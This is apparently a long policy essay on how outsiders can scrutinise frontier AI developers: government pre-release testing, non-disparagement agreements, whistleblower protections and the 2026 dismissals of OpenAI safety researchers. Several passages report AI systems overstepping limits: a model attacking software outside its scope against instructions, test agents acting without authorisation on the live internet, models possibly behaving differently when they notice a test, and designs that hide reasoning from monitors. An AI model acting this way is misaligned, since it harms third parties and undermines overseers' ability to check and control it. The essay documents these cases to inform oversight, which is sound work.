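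AISI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a security test in a simulated environment and checked whether it attacked software outside its assigned scope. Astra did so in a substantial minority of runs, much more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It still did so occasionally when AISI clarified the instructions. Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results.

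OpenAI could have acted on these findings only if it received them before 3 September. Help Net Security doesn't report when AISI got the model or when OpenAI learned the results. Even if OpenAI had the results by then, it could have argued for going ahead because the released version had classifiers designed to block this behaviour. It might still have responded to the findings by adding monitoring or starting with fewer customers.

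However, AISI published its findings 25 days after Astra's release began, so until then customers had to decide whether to use the model without knowing what AISI had found. On the same day that AISI published, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of a similar problem, but no public evidence shows that AISI's work influenced the decision.

AISI was somewhat faster with the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, publishing its tests about two weeks after the November release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards. The model completed AISI's hardest simulated attack on a company network in every attempt. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* adds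 that a setup error had placed the model further inside the network than AISI intended.

AISI can have good reasons to publish late, since the developer needs time to fix what the testers found and a hasty report could help attackers. But it could still publish a short summary on release day and keep the technical details for later.

### What governments do with the results

The GPT-6.2 tests gave the British government a little time to act. AISI shared the findings with the Prime Minister before it published them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the National Cyber Security Centre then warned that some businesses' networks could be at risk and advised them to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. If the government had issued the warning before the model's release, businesses would have had at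 least two more weeks to prepare.

Governments can also learn from what companies choose to disclose. Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026) reported that in December the NSA urged organisations to upgrade their encryption after AI companies told it about discoveries that affect the security of some current systems. In October, the US institute and two security agencies used the institute's testing experience to write ten recommended practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. The practices include notifying the government but are voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

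Congress could turn such recommendations into law. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as eager to investigate AI companies. A legislator who has seen test results can write a narrower and better-aimed law than one who has only read news coverage. This is one reason a hasty developer might prefer not to share test results.

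### What access reveals about a developer

Granting access is still only a modest sign of caution. The testers can't block a release, and much of what they find may stay private, so a hasty developer has less to fear from them than from a reviewer with a veto. The developer may also gain commercially from taking part. Under the American order, participating developers help choose who gets early access. The newsletter hightechir, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, also quotes an assessment that companies will probably join "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later", which both careful and hasty companies would want to do.

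Pressure from the government weakens the signal further. After the export controls on Anthropic, outsiders can't tell whether a developer that submits its next model wants expert testing or fears that its launch will be blocked.

A developer can also leave a voluntary scheme, and if neither side has to disclose participation, it can do so without outsiders knowing. It might submit a chatbot in March and withhold a more dangerous model in September, and outsiders would still think it works with the government. A developer could fix this on its own, without revealing how its models work, by publishing which governments tested each major model, when they got access, which version they received and which safeguards were off.

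Like private evaluators, government testers may soften their reports to keep their access. Suppose an institute hopes to test ten more of a company's models and thinks a harsh report has a 30% chance of ending the relationship. Publishing it would reduce the expected number of future tests from ten to seven. Its staff could sincerely conclude that a milder report would do more for safety in the long run. The European Commission faces this problem less because it can compel access to models on the EU market.

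AISI's published work is some evidence against this worry. Its reports on Astra embarrassed OpenAI, but the company still gave AISI GPT-6.2 before release. However, outsiders see only the reports AISI chose to publish, not the drafts or any findings it left out.

### Political pressure and leaks

Some people worry more about politicians having too much power over releases than about testers being too weak. Even without a licensing law, officials could use their influence over launches to punish a critic. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon over being designated a supply-chain risk when the Commerce Department restricted its models. Tom's Hardware quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warning that government involvement in choosing trusted partners could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

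Conner imagines officials letting one political party have a new model before an election but not the other. He also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Without published rules or reasons, outsiders can't tell a justified restriction from a vindictive one. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. That would give the government more formal power than the June order did, but make that power harder to abuse.

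Developers also have reason to worry about leaks, as they do with private evaluators. The June order promises protection, but Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the order leaves the specific safeguards for model weights and trade secrets to be set later.

Government tests can also go wrong. In a cyber test that AISI ran on 28 July, AI agents acted without authorisation on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs and targeted real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Most of these runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI published an account of the incident and later described changes to its security. A developer could reasonably ask for proof of such changes before handing over a model with its safeguards off.

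Governments should keep the tests and the models secret, because a leak could help an attacker or let developers train for the tests. They have much less reason to hide who decides, what deadlines apply and how a company can appeal.

### Telling governments before training

Testing shortly before release also comes too late for problems that arise earlier, such as the Hugging Face attack. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes that companies tell governments about a large training run before it starts. They would share:

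- the expected dates, computing power and location of the run
- a description of the data, for example whether it includes biological sequences
- the capabilities they expect, and whether the model may approach a danger threshold
- how they will monitor the model during training and protect it from theft
- who will test it, and how much time and support the testers will have

Officials could check a company's claims about a planned training run against one another. More computing power and data generally produce a more capable model, so officials would have reason to question a company that planned its largest run ever but predicted no new capabilities. Testers could also reserve staff for the weeks when they would be needed, which would make better use of a 30-day testing window.

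Belfield thinks the burden would be small because companies already have this information. He accepts that some of it is commercially sensitive, since training dates hint at launch dates and computing power hints at costs. He suggests giving the full details only to governments where publishing them would do too much harm. He also thinks sharing plans publicly or with a government, rather than privately among competitors, should not raise the antitrust concerns that a joint pause would.

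He warned that governments that first learn of a powerful model from a company's launch announcement might overreact. Anthropic had given the US government some warning of Mythos 5 by announcing an earlier Mythos model in April, but the government imposed its controls only after the launch. If officials had raised their concerns about safeguards during training, Anthropic might have resolved them without taking the models away from customers.

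Sharing plans early would also let officials hold a company to them. If a company said in March that outside testers would have six weeks with a model, then gave them four days in September, officials would know the plan had changed and could ask why before the launch.

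## Releasing former employees from non-disparagement agreements

Evaluators and officials mostly see what a developer agrees to show them, but former employees have already seen how the company works. The developer can therefore influence what they tell outsiders only through contracts, money and personal ties. Until May 2024, OpenAI used contracts and money to stop former employees from criticising it, but it then gave up much of that power within a week.

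### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, an ownership stake that employees earn, or "vest", over time. Vested equity normally belongs to the employee. When people left, OpenAI asked them to sign a general release, a contract that waived their legal claims against the company and included a non-disparagement agreement. Piper (2024) revealed on 17 May, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, that the contract forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, often worth millions of dollars.

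Five days later Vox published some of the documents. One letter told people to sign within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested equity. In two cases the paperwork expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one person asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

Another former employee refused to sign and sought legal advice. OpenAI then sent him new documents, threatening instead to exclude him from future tender offers unless he signed. Tender offers are occasional events that a private company arranges so shareholders can sell their shares. He would have kept his equity but might have waited years for a chance to sell it.

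Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, also refused. He had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached AGI, and he believed that refusing would cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would, so he apparently risked less than he thought. His refusal still made his criticism easier to believe, because someone with only a mild complaint would be unlikely to refuse while expecting to lose that much.

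### What executives said they knew

Altman apologised on 18 May and wrote that he had not known about the threat to people's equity but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

The documents make these accounts harder to accept. Kwon had signed a letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that held the staff's equity. Those papers included the 60-day condition, let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero, and gave it complete discretion over who could sell in a tender offer. Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not directly answer.

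Chief executives sometimes sign long documents without reading every clause, so Altman may have been telling the truth. It is less plausible that nobody in senior management understood a threat the company was emailing to departing staff. Even by their own account, the executives failed to notice for about five years how OpenAI was silencing its critics.

### The release and its exception

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. According to CNBC, the memo also said OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement terms, and the company promised to remove them from its standard exit paperwork. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said the release covered "a majority of past employees".

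OpenAI made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. This is partly reasonable, because a former employee may value that promise and OpenAI shouldn't cancel it without their consent. But OpenAI could have released the employee from their promise and kept its own. People who negotiate a mutual agreement are also likely to be senior or to have left after a dispute, so the exception may cover some of those with the most to say. Neither news report gives the number of people the exception covers.

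### Why a release can be informative

A developer that releases its former employees from non-disparagement agreements lets hundreds of people decide for themselves whether a criticism deserves to be public. It didn't choose them for that role, and it can't dismiss them the way OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026. A release should also do more harm to a careless developer than to a careful one, because the careless developer's former employees have more to reveal. Spence's theory requires this difference for a signal to be informative.

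The developer also can't easily reverse a release. To silence people again, it would need each person's agreement, and one of them might tell a journalist about the request. It could still put the old clause back into the contracts of people who leave later.

How well former employees are protected depends on the wording of the company's assurance. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the online forum LessWrong, drew replies from several of them. In one email, OpenAI said that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, while a person who had worked there in 2017 received an email releasing them from the clause outright. The release offers more protection because it ends the obligation, whereas a company can change its intentions. Another former employee, who had gone on to work at METR, noted that the original contract allowed changes only in writing signed by both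 sides, so the legal status of OpenAI's email was unclear. A court might well refuse to let OpenAI punish someone who had relied on its written assurance, but a cautious person would avoid testing this.

OpenAI's release of former employees is weak evidence of its intentions because it came six days after Piper's first article. By then, staff were losing trust in the company because of the agreements. One employee who resigned in early June wrote on an internal channel that his trust in the leadership was "completely broken". A careless company that needed to keep skilled researchers would have released people too. If Kwon's team did notice the problem a month earlier, OpenAI could have sent a much stronger signal by releasing everyone before a journalist found out.

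### What still keeps former employees quiet

A released employee still has a duty of confidentiality, so they can call OpenAI reckless but may not be able to describe the internal test that convinced them. The former employee at METR thought this duty mattered more than the non-disparagement clause, which added a restriction only on criticism based on public information.

Saunders's *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* distinguishes trade secrets, which could help another company copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. A developer could keep protecting its trade secrets while letting people disclose other information about risks. OpenAI didn't do this when it released former employees from non-disparagement agreements in May. After the scandal, it did publish its policy on raising concerns, as AIWI, a group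 that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, points out. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), only three of eight developers scored any points for stating explicitly that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent safety-related whistleblowing.

OpenAI also kept control over when people could sell their shares. According to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024), in at least two tender offers OpenAI let former employees sell no more than $2 million of shares, while current employees could sell $10 million. OpenAI aimed to hold about one such sale a year. At that pace, a former employee with $10 million of shares would have needed five years to sell what a current employee could sell at once.

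OpenAI put former employees who worked for competitors in a separate group. It said it had to give everyone in the same sale certain information, which had included unannounced dealings with Microsoft. That concern is legitimate, but the separate grouping also made joining a competitor less attractive. When CNBC asked about the rules, OpenAI replied that "all eligible" current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed. It didn't say who would be eligible in future.

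Later in June, OpenAI relaxed these rules, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). It gave current and former employees, including those at competitors, the same sales limit. It also promised not to enforce a clause that let it buy back former employees' equity at "fair market value". The clause had alarmed people because they had declared the equity's value as zero to the tax authorities when they received it. Current employees would still have priority if people wanted to sell more shares than investors would buy.

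OpenAI seems to have followed the new policy. Fortune (2024) reported that the looser rules applied to a sale late that year, and Clark (2025) reported in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* that former employees were among the planned sellers. But a company policy is easier to change than a contract. A stock market listing would protect critics better, because they could then sell their shares without OpenAI's help.

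Individual settlements are another gap. OpenAI promised to remove the clause from its "standard" paperwork, which leaves it free to negotiate a special agreement with someone it wants to keep quiet. An employee who leaves after a dispute might accept such terms for a large payment.

Former employees may also hold back criticism because they hope to work with the company again, and no contract can remove that restraint. The former employee at METR said a developer might become less keen to collaborate with a critic, enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. Some researchers also stay quiet because they want others to see them as neutral experts. These pressures are probably stronger in AI safety than in most fields, because few organisations can offer access to frontier models.

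### Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic also used non-disparagement agreements, but it offered people extra money to sign and did not threaten what they had already earned. In 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had routinely included such terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, had never tied them to vested equity, and had been removing them since 1 June (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*). McCandlish added that anyone who had signed could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

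Companies have ordinary reasons to want these clauses, since a former employee can give a one-sided account of a dismissal that the company may be unable to answer without revealing private information. Someone who refuses a severance payment also gives up much less than someone who risks years of equity. But Anthropic had also hidden some of its agreements. McCandlish at first wrote that some had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. A forum user, habryka, called this a "straightforward lie", because at least one agreement had explicitly forbidden people to mention it. McCandlish then clarified that Anthropic did not deny having offered confidential agreements.

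Neel Nanda, who left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months, accepted a cash payment for signing a non-disparagement agreement. He wrote that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely. Anthropic released him completely when he asked, and he encouraged others to ask.

For former employees who did not ask to be released, Anthropic's promise was narrower than OpenAI's because it covered only safety concerns. If a former employee said that Anthropic had misled its investors about how quickly it planned to release new models, the employee might consider that a safety problem, but Anthropic might call it a business dispute. Anthropic also said it would continue to honour mutual agreements.

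Anthropic made its statement after OpenAI's scandal, when critics had already begun asking about Anthropic's own contracts. One critic asked why Anthropic hadn't disclosed its practice as soon as the news about OpenAI broke. Still, Anthropic began removing the terms within about two weeks of Piper's article, which suggests that it learned from OpenAI's scandal.

Outsiders know less about the exit agreements of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Google DeepMind's staff are covered by the code of conduct of its parent company, Alphabet. Meta's code refers to a whistleblowing policy, and xAI had described its own policy in a survey. These documents concern how employees report problems, and a company with an excellent reporting policy could still ask everyone who leaves to sign a non-disparagement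 agreement.

### How an outsider could check a release

The secrecy of OpenAI's agreements made the release hard to verify. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* counted over 500 people who might have signed, only five of whom had publicly reported their release when the post appeared. The others may have been released too. One former employee explained that the email he received released him from the duty not to criticise the company, but apparently not from the duty to keep the agreement secret, so he asked OpenAI for permission before saying anything.

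The post invited anyone who was free to speak to say so publicly. The idea came from "warrant canaries", notices in which a company states that it has received no secret government demand for its customers' data. If the company later removes the notice, readers can guess that it has received one. Similarly, if most former employees confirm that they are free to speak, the silence of the rest becomes more noticeable. Silence is still weak evidence that any one person is bound by an agreement, since that person may not have seen the request.

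A developer could make checking much easier by first releasing everyone from any duty to keep the agreement secret, then publishing its standard exit contract, the text of its release letter, and the number of people it had not released. An independent evaluator could then interview former employees chosen at random. If the developer had secretly left out one person in ten, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. The evaluator should also contact everyone who had left a senior safety post, because a developer with something to hide would be most likely to leave those people out.

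### What former employees did next

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier developers published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI. The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- The company will not use contracts to forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics through their vested equity.
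- It will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- It will let current and former employees raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI's release had largely met the first principle for people who had already left, but not the fourth. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because they focused on illegal activity, while many AI risks were not yet regulated.

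Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the letter came with few specific allegations and suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain this. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in press coverage apparently concerned the GPT-4 test in Bing, which Microsoft first denied and later confirmed. A vague allegation from someone who can't reveal details may therefore deserve more attention than it seems to.

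Six of the 13 signatories withheld their names, including two who had already left OpenAI. Those two signed 12 days after the release, so something other than the standard non-disparagement clause may have worried them.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court hearing Musk's lawsuit to consider a brief opposing the company's plan to end its nonprofit's control. The old non-disparagement agreement would have made it very risky to side publicly with OpenAI's opponent in court.

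The release doesn't account for all the criticism. Kokotajlo had never signed the exit agreement. Before the company released anyone, Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on long-term risks, complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, published her criticisms the day before the release. Like Kokotajlo, she wasn't subject to the agreement.

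### When silence counts in a company's favour

If a developer's former employees are free to speak but raise no alarms, an outsider may take this as a good sign. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of them would have known about a serious problem and how likely each would have been to reveal it.

Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is hiding a serious problem. If it is, 20 former employees know about the problem, and each decides independently whether to speak. Nobody reports a problem that doesn't exist. The table uses invented figures to show how likely the outsider should think a problem is after hearing nothing.

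| Situation of former employees | Chance that each would speak | Chance that at least one would speak | Chance of a serious problem after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a non-disparagement agreement | 1% | 18% | 45% |
| Released, but with broad confidentiality duties | 5% | 64% | 26% |
| Also free to disclose information about risks | 10% | 88% | 11% |

In the first row, silence barely changes the outsider's view. The release makes silence more informative, and permission to disclose information about risks makes it more informative still. But if only two people would know about a problem, their silence would leave the chance of a problem at 45% even if both were completely free to speak. Silence is therefore better evidence about a company's general culture, which hundreds of people have seen, than about a particular secret project.

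Silence is also weaker evidence than the table suggests, because former employees don't decide independently. If all 20 own shares they hope to sell next year, worry about that sale may keep them all quiet. An employee who left last month may also still be deciding what to say, and someone who left three years ago knows little about the newest model.

Polite departures are even weaker evidence. When Ilya Sutskever resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Six months earlier he had voted to dismiss Altman. Fortune (2025) mentioned reports that he and Mira Murati had questioned Altman's suitability for the job around that time. Sutskever may have changed his mind, but an outsider who read only his farewell message would not have known that he had ever had doubts.

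Outsiders shouldn't automatically count former employees' criticism against a developer. Some critics work for competitors or have personal grievances, and a company that lets former employees speak freely may attract more complaints than a worse company that doesn't. To compare two developers fairly, an outsider needs to know what each one's former employees are allowed to say.

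## Whether current employees can speak

Former employees' knowledge soon goes out of date. Someone who left a developer a year ago can describe its culture, but only people who still work there know what the newest model did in last week's tests. Current employees also have more to lose by speaking. If they are dismissed, they lose their salary, their unvested equity and their access to the evidence. Most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is legal, so employees need to know which reasons are illegal and what further protection their company has promised.

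### What SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the law that makes large developers follow their own safety frameworks, also protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a policy or contract to stop these "covered employees" from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself, and it may not punish them for doing so. Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but not proof.

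An employee can send the report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to whoever used it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

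An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. A judge can grant her protection during the case, and must consider whether the retaliation would discourage her colleagues from reporting. If she wins, the company may have to pay her lawyers.

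It is unclear how many people can use these rights. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that "covered employee" could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people assigned to catastrophic risks. California's general whistleblower statute protects other employees who report violations of the law, but not those who report dangers that are legal. A product manager who learned that a model could help someone build a weapon might have no protection if the company had broken no rule. SB 53 also does not cover contractors, although developers often hire them to test models.

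The danger must also be large enough to meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not count.

The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every ten and a half minutes. A lawsuit by the employee is a bigger deterrent.

### European rules and the federal bill

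In the European Union, the AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the act. The directive protects contractors and, unlike SB 53, relatives of the whistleblower. Protecting relatives matters in AI because spouses often work in the same industry. However, the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it would probably do little for a researcher employed in San Francisco. It also protects only reports of violations, not of dangers in general, though the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to manage serious risks, so ignoring such a risk could also be a violation.

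The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company had broken no law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that this standard is considerably broader than California's, because courts have not taken the phrase to require a catastrophe. The bill would also override contracts that force employees to take such disputes to arbitration, where the public can't follow them. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, an employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay.

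In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, as KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) explains. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley and a Democratic senator, Chris Coons, had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. If neither route succeeds before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the protections in the next one.

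A package of AI bills in the House could strengthen or weaken protections for employees who speak out. The original draft had its own whistleblower protections, but it would have replaced state frontier safety laws with federal ones. Depending on the final text, Californian employees could lose some of their current protection. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that one of the package's sponsors hoped to have a combined bill ready for a vote in December.

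### The same warning to different people

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco who is responsible for monitoring her company's AI agents discovers that the monitoring software has been off for a month, although the company's safety framework says it always runs. SB 53 protects her if she writes to the attorney general, because breaking the framework violates the law. But if she posts the same information online, the company could fire her for revealing confidential information, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect her.

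The table compares her position with that of an engineer in an EU country, and with what the federal bill would add.

| Whom she tells | SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill, if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| A government authority | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| An outside evaluator such as METR | Not on the list of recipients | Only if she meets the conditions for going public | Apparently not protected |
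| A journalist or the public | Not explicitly protected | Protected in some cases, such as imminent danger or the authorities' failure to act | Apparently not protected |

Employees have good reasons to go to the authorities first. An attorney general can demand documents and keep trade secrets confidential, while attackers might learn from a public post that nobody is watching the agents. But the official who receives the report may not understand it, and the Institute for Law & AI doubts that California's attorney general has a clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law.

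An outsider judging the company also learns very little from such a report. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests, though from 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary every year. Even a summary of few reports could be revealing. The attorney general's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Vanguard USA. If employees had reported almost none of these incidents, they either considered the incidents too minor for the law or didn't trust the channel.

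### Company policies on raising concerns

Developers have also written their own rules for reporting concerns. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI invites any employee to report a breach of the framework under the company's published policy on raising concerns. In the 2024 edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report noncompliance, protection from retaliation, and a way to take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the board.

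These policies bind a developer most firmly where the law requires the same thing. A large developer can't abolish its anonymous channel, because SB 53 requires one. But a company can usually rewrite its staff policy. It also investigates the complaint, decides whether the employee has broken another rule, and chooses the punishment.

The anonymous channel has weaknesses too. SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid a company to look for the person who made a report, and if only a dozen people knew about the problem, the company could probably guess who it was. An employee can use the channel in good faith, but if the company identifies and punishes them, SB 53 protects them only if they also had reasonable cause for their belief. They may not know in advance whether a court would agree that they did.

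### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

All three had worked on keeping a model's chain of thought readable, so that people can check the reasoning it writes out. Over the summer they worried that new model designs would hide more of this reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt such designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one by August. Balesni said that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, he shared a version without company secrets.

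Korbak dealt with Greenblatt for another reason. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the records. They communicated through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak, and its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

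The two sides disagree about most of what this shows:

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | Because they raised safety concerns or worked closely with outside groups | Because they broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once |
| Did they reveal secrets? | They never shared confidential information outside the company | They mishandled sensitive information, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator |
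| Could they contact outsiders this way? | The contact was within their mandate, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice | It had not approved Signal, though this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals |
| Why did Wang open an executive's email? | By mistake, and she reported it at once. She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier | The access itself was not the problem |
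| Did OpenAI explain its decision? | Only verbally and without details | It generally keeps employment matters private |

Greenblatt also denies giving confidential information to The Information. The three researchers denied being the source of the leak in a letter to OpenAI, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Korbak wrote that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a note in which OpenAI's research leaders replied, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." They added that the company was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes.

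Both sides agree that the researchers were in contact with outside safety experts, partly over Signal. Nobody has shown publicly that any of the three leaked a secret, or that OpenAI dismissed them for their opinions. Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI may have authorised Balesni to talk to Greenblatt, but not on a private phone. A company can also enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient.

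OpenAI's refusal to give details protects its secrets and perhaps the researchers' privacy, but it leaves other staff unsure which rule the three broke. Their safest course is then to avoid outside experts altogether. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties. His account is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, but OpenAI's silence could have this effect even if the dismissals were justified.

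The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but it has not done so. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations on outside evaluators and readable reasoning, and in November it announced agreements with four evaluators, including METR. No outside body appears to have ruled on the dismissals.

SB 53 might be of only limited help to the researchers. They were probably covered employees, but METR and Redwood are not among the law's listed recipients for protected disclosures. The researchers' warnings to executives could qualify if they had reasonable cause to believe that designs OpenAI was still discussing posed a specific and substantial danger. If a court agreed, and found that the warnings contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed the researchers anyway. The public might then learn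 much more about what happened.

OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In April 2024 it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, though Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked. In January 2026 it dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. These cases don't prove a pattern of retaliation, because a company with thousands of employees will sometimes have to dismiss a critic for a good reason, but outsiders had no way to check the reason in any of them.

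### Two resignations

An employee who doesn't want to risk dismissal can resign before speaking. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, did so in early September 2026, days after reading METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. He warned publicly that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. The warning spread widely, and within days Amodei and Altman endorsed the idea of pacing frontier research. David Robinson, a safety lead at OpenAI, resigned after the company's September incident and criticized it in The Atlantic. According to Asianet Newsable, he wrote that OpenAI's "culture is broken" and that its reliance on trial and error guaranteed periodic failures.

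Neither Coxon nor Robinson needed to reveal a secret to make his case. Coxon's warning was about what researchers believed, and the report that alarmed him was public and concerned a different company. Robinson could say more about his employer, because he had worked there for three and a half years and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He described a culture of "extreme confidence" and "perpetual sprints", but OpenAI had already disclosed the incidents he cited.

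NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity vested, so he probably gave up a large sum. Robinson gave up a senior job and any equity that had yet to vest. These sacrifices make their warnings more credible, just as Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement made his more credible. A critic who stays has usually given up less, but can still see the next test results. By resigning, Robinson also lost his say in what OpenAI's future safety reports would contain. If only people willing to resign can speak, the public hears from each of them once and the company loses an attentive employee.

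### What a developer can reasonably keep secret

Developers need secrecy for reasons besides profit. A detailed account of a flaw in an AI agent's controls could help someone exploit it before the company fixes it. The leak about Astra's design created a different risk, because rivals might copy the technique if they believed that hiding a model's reasoning made it stronger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", but he also worried about starting a race to build models that people can't monitor.

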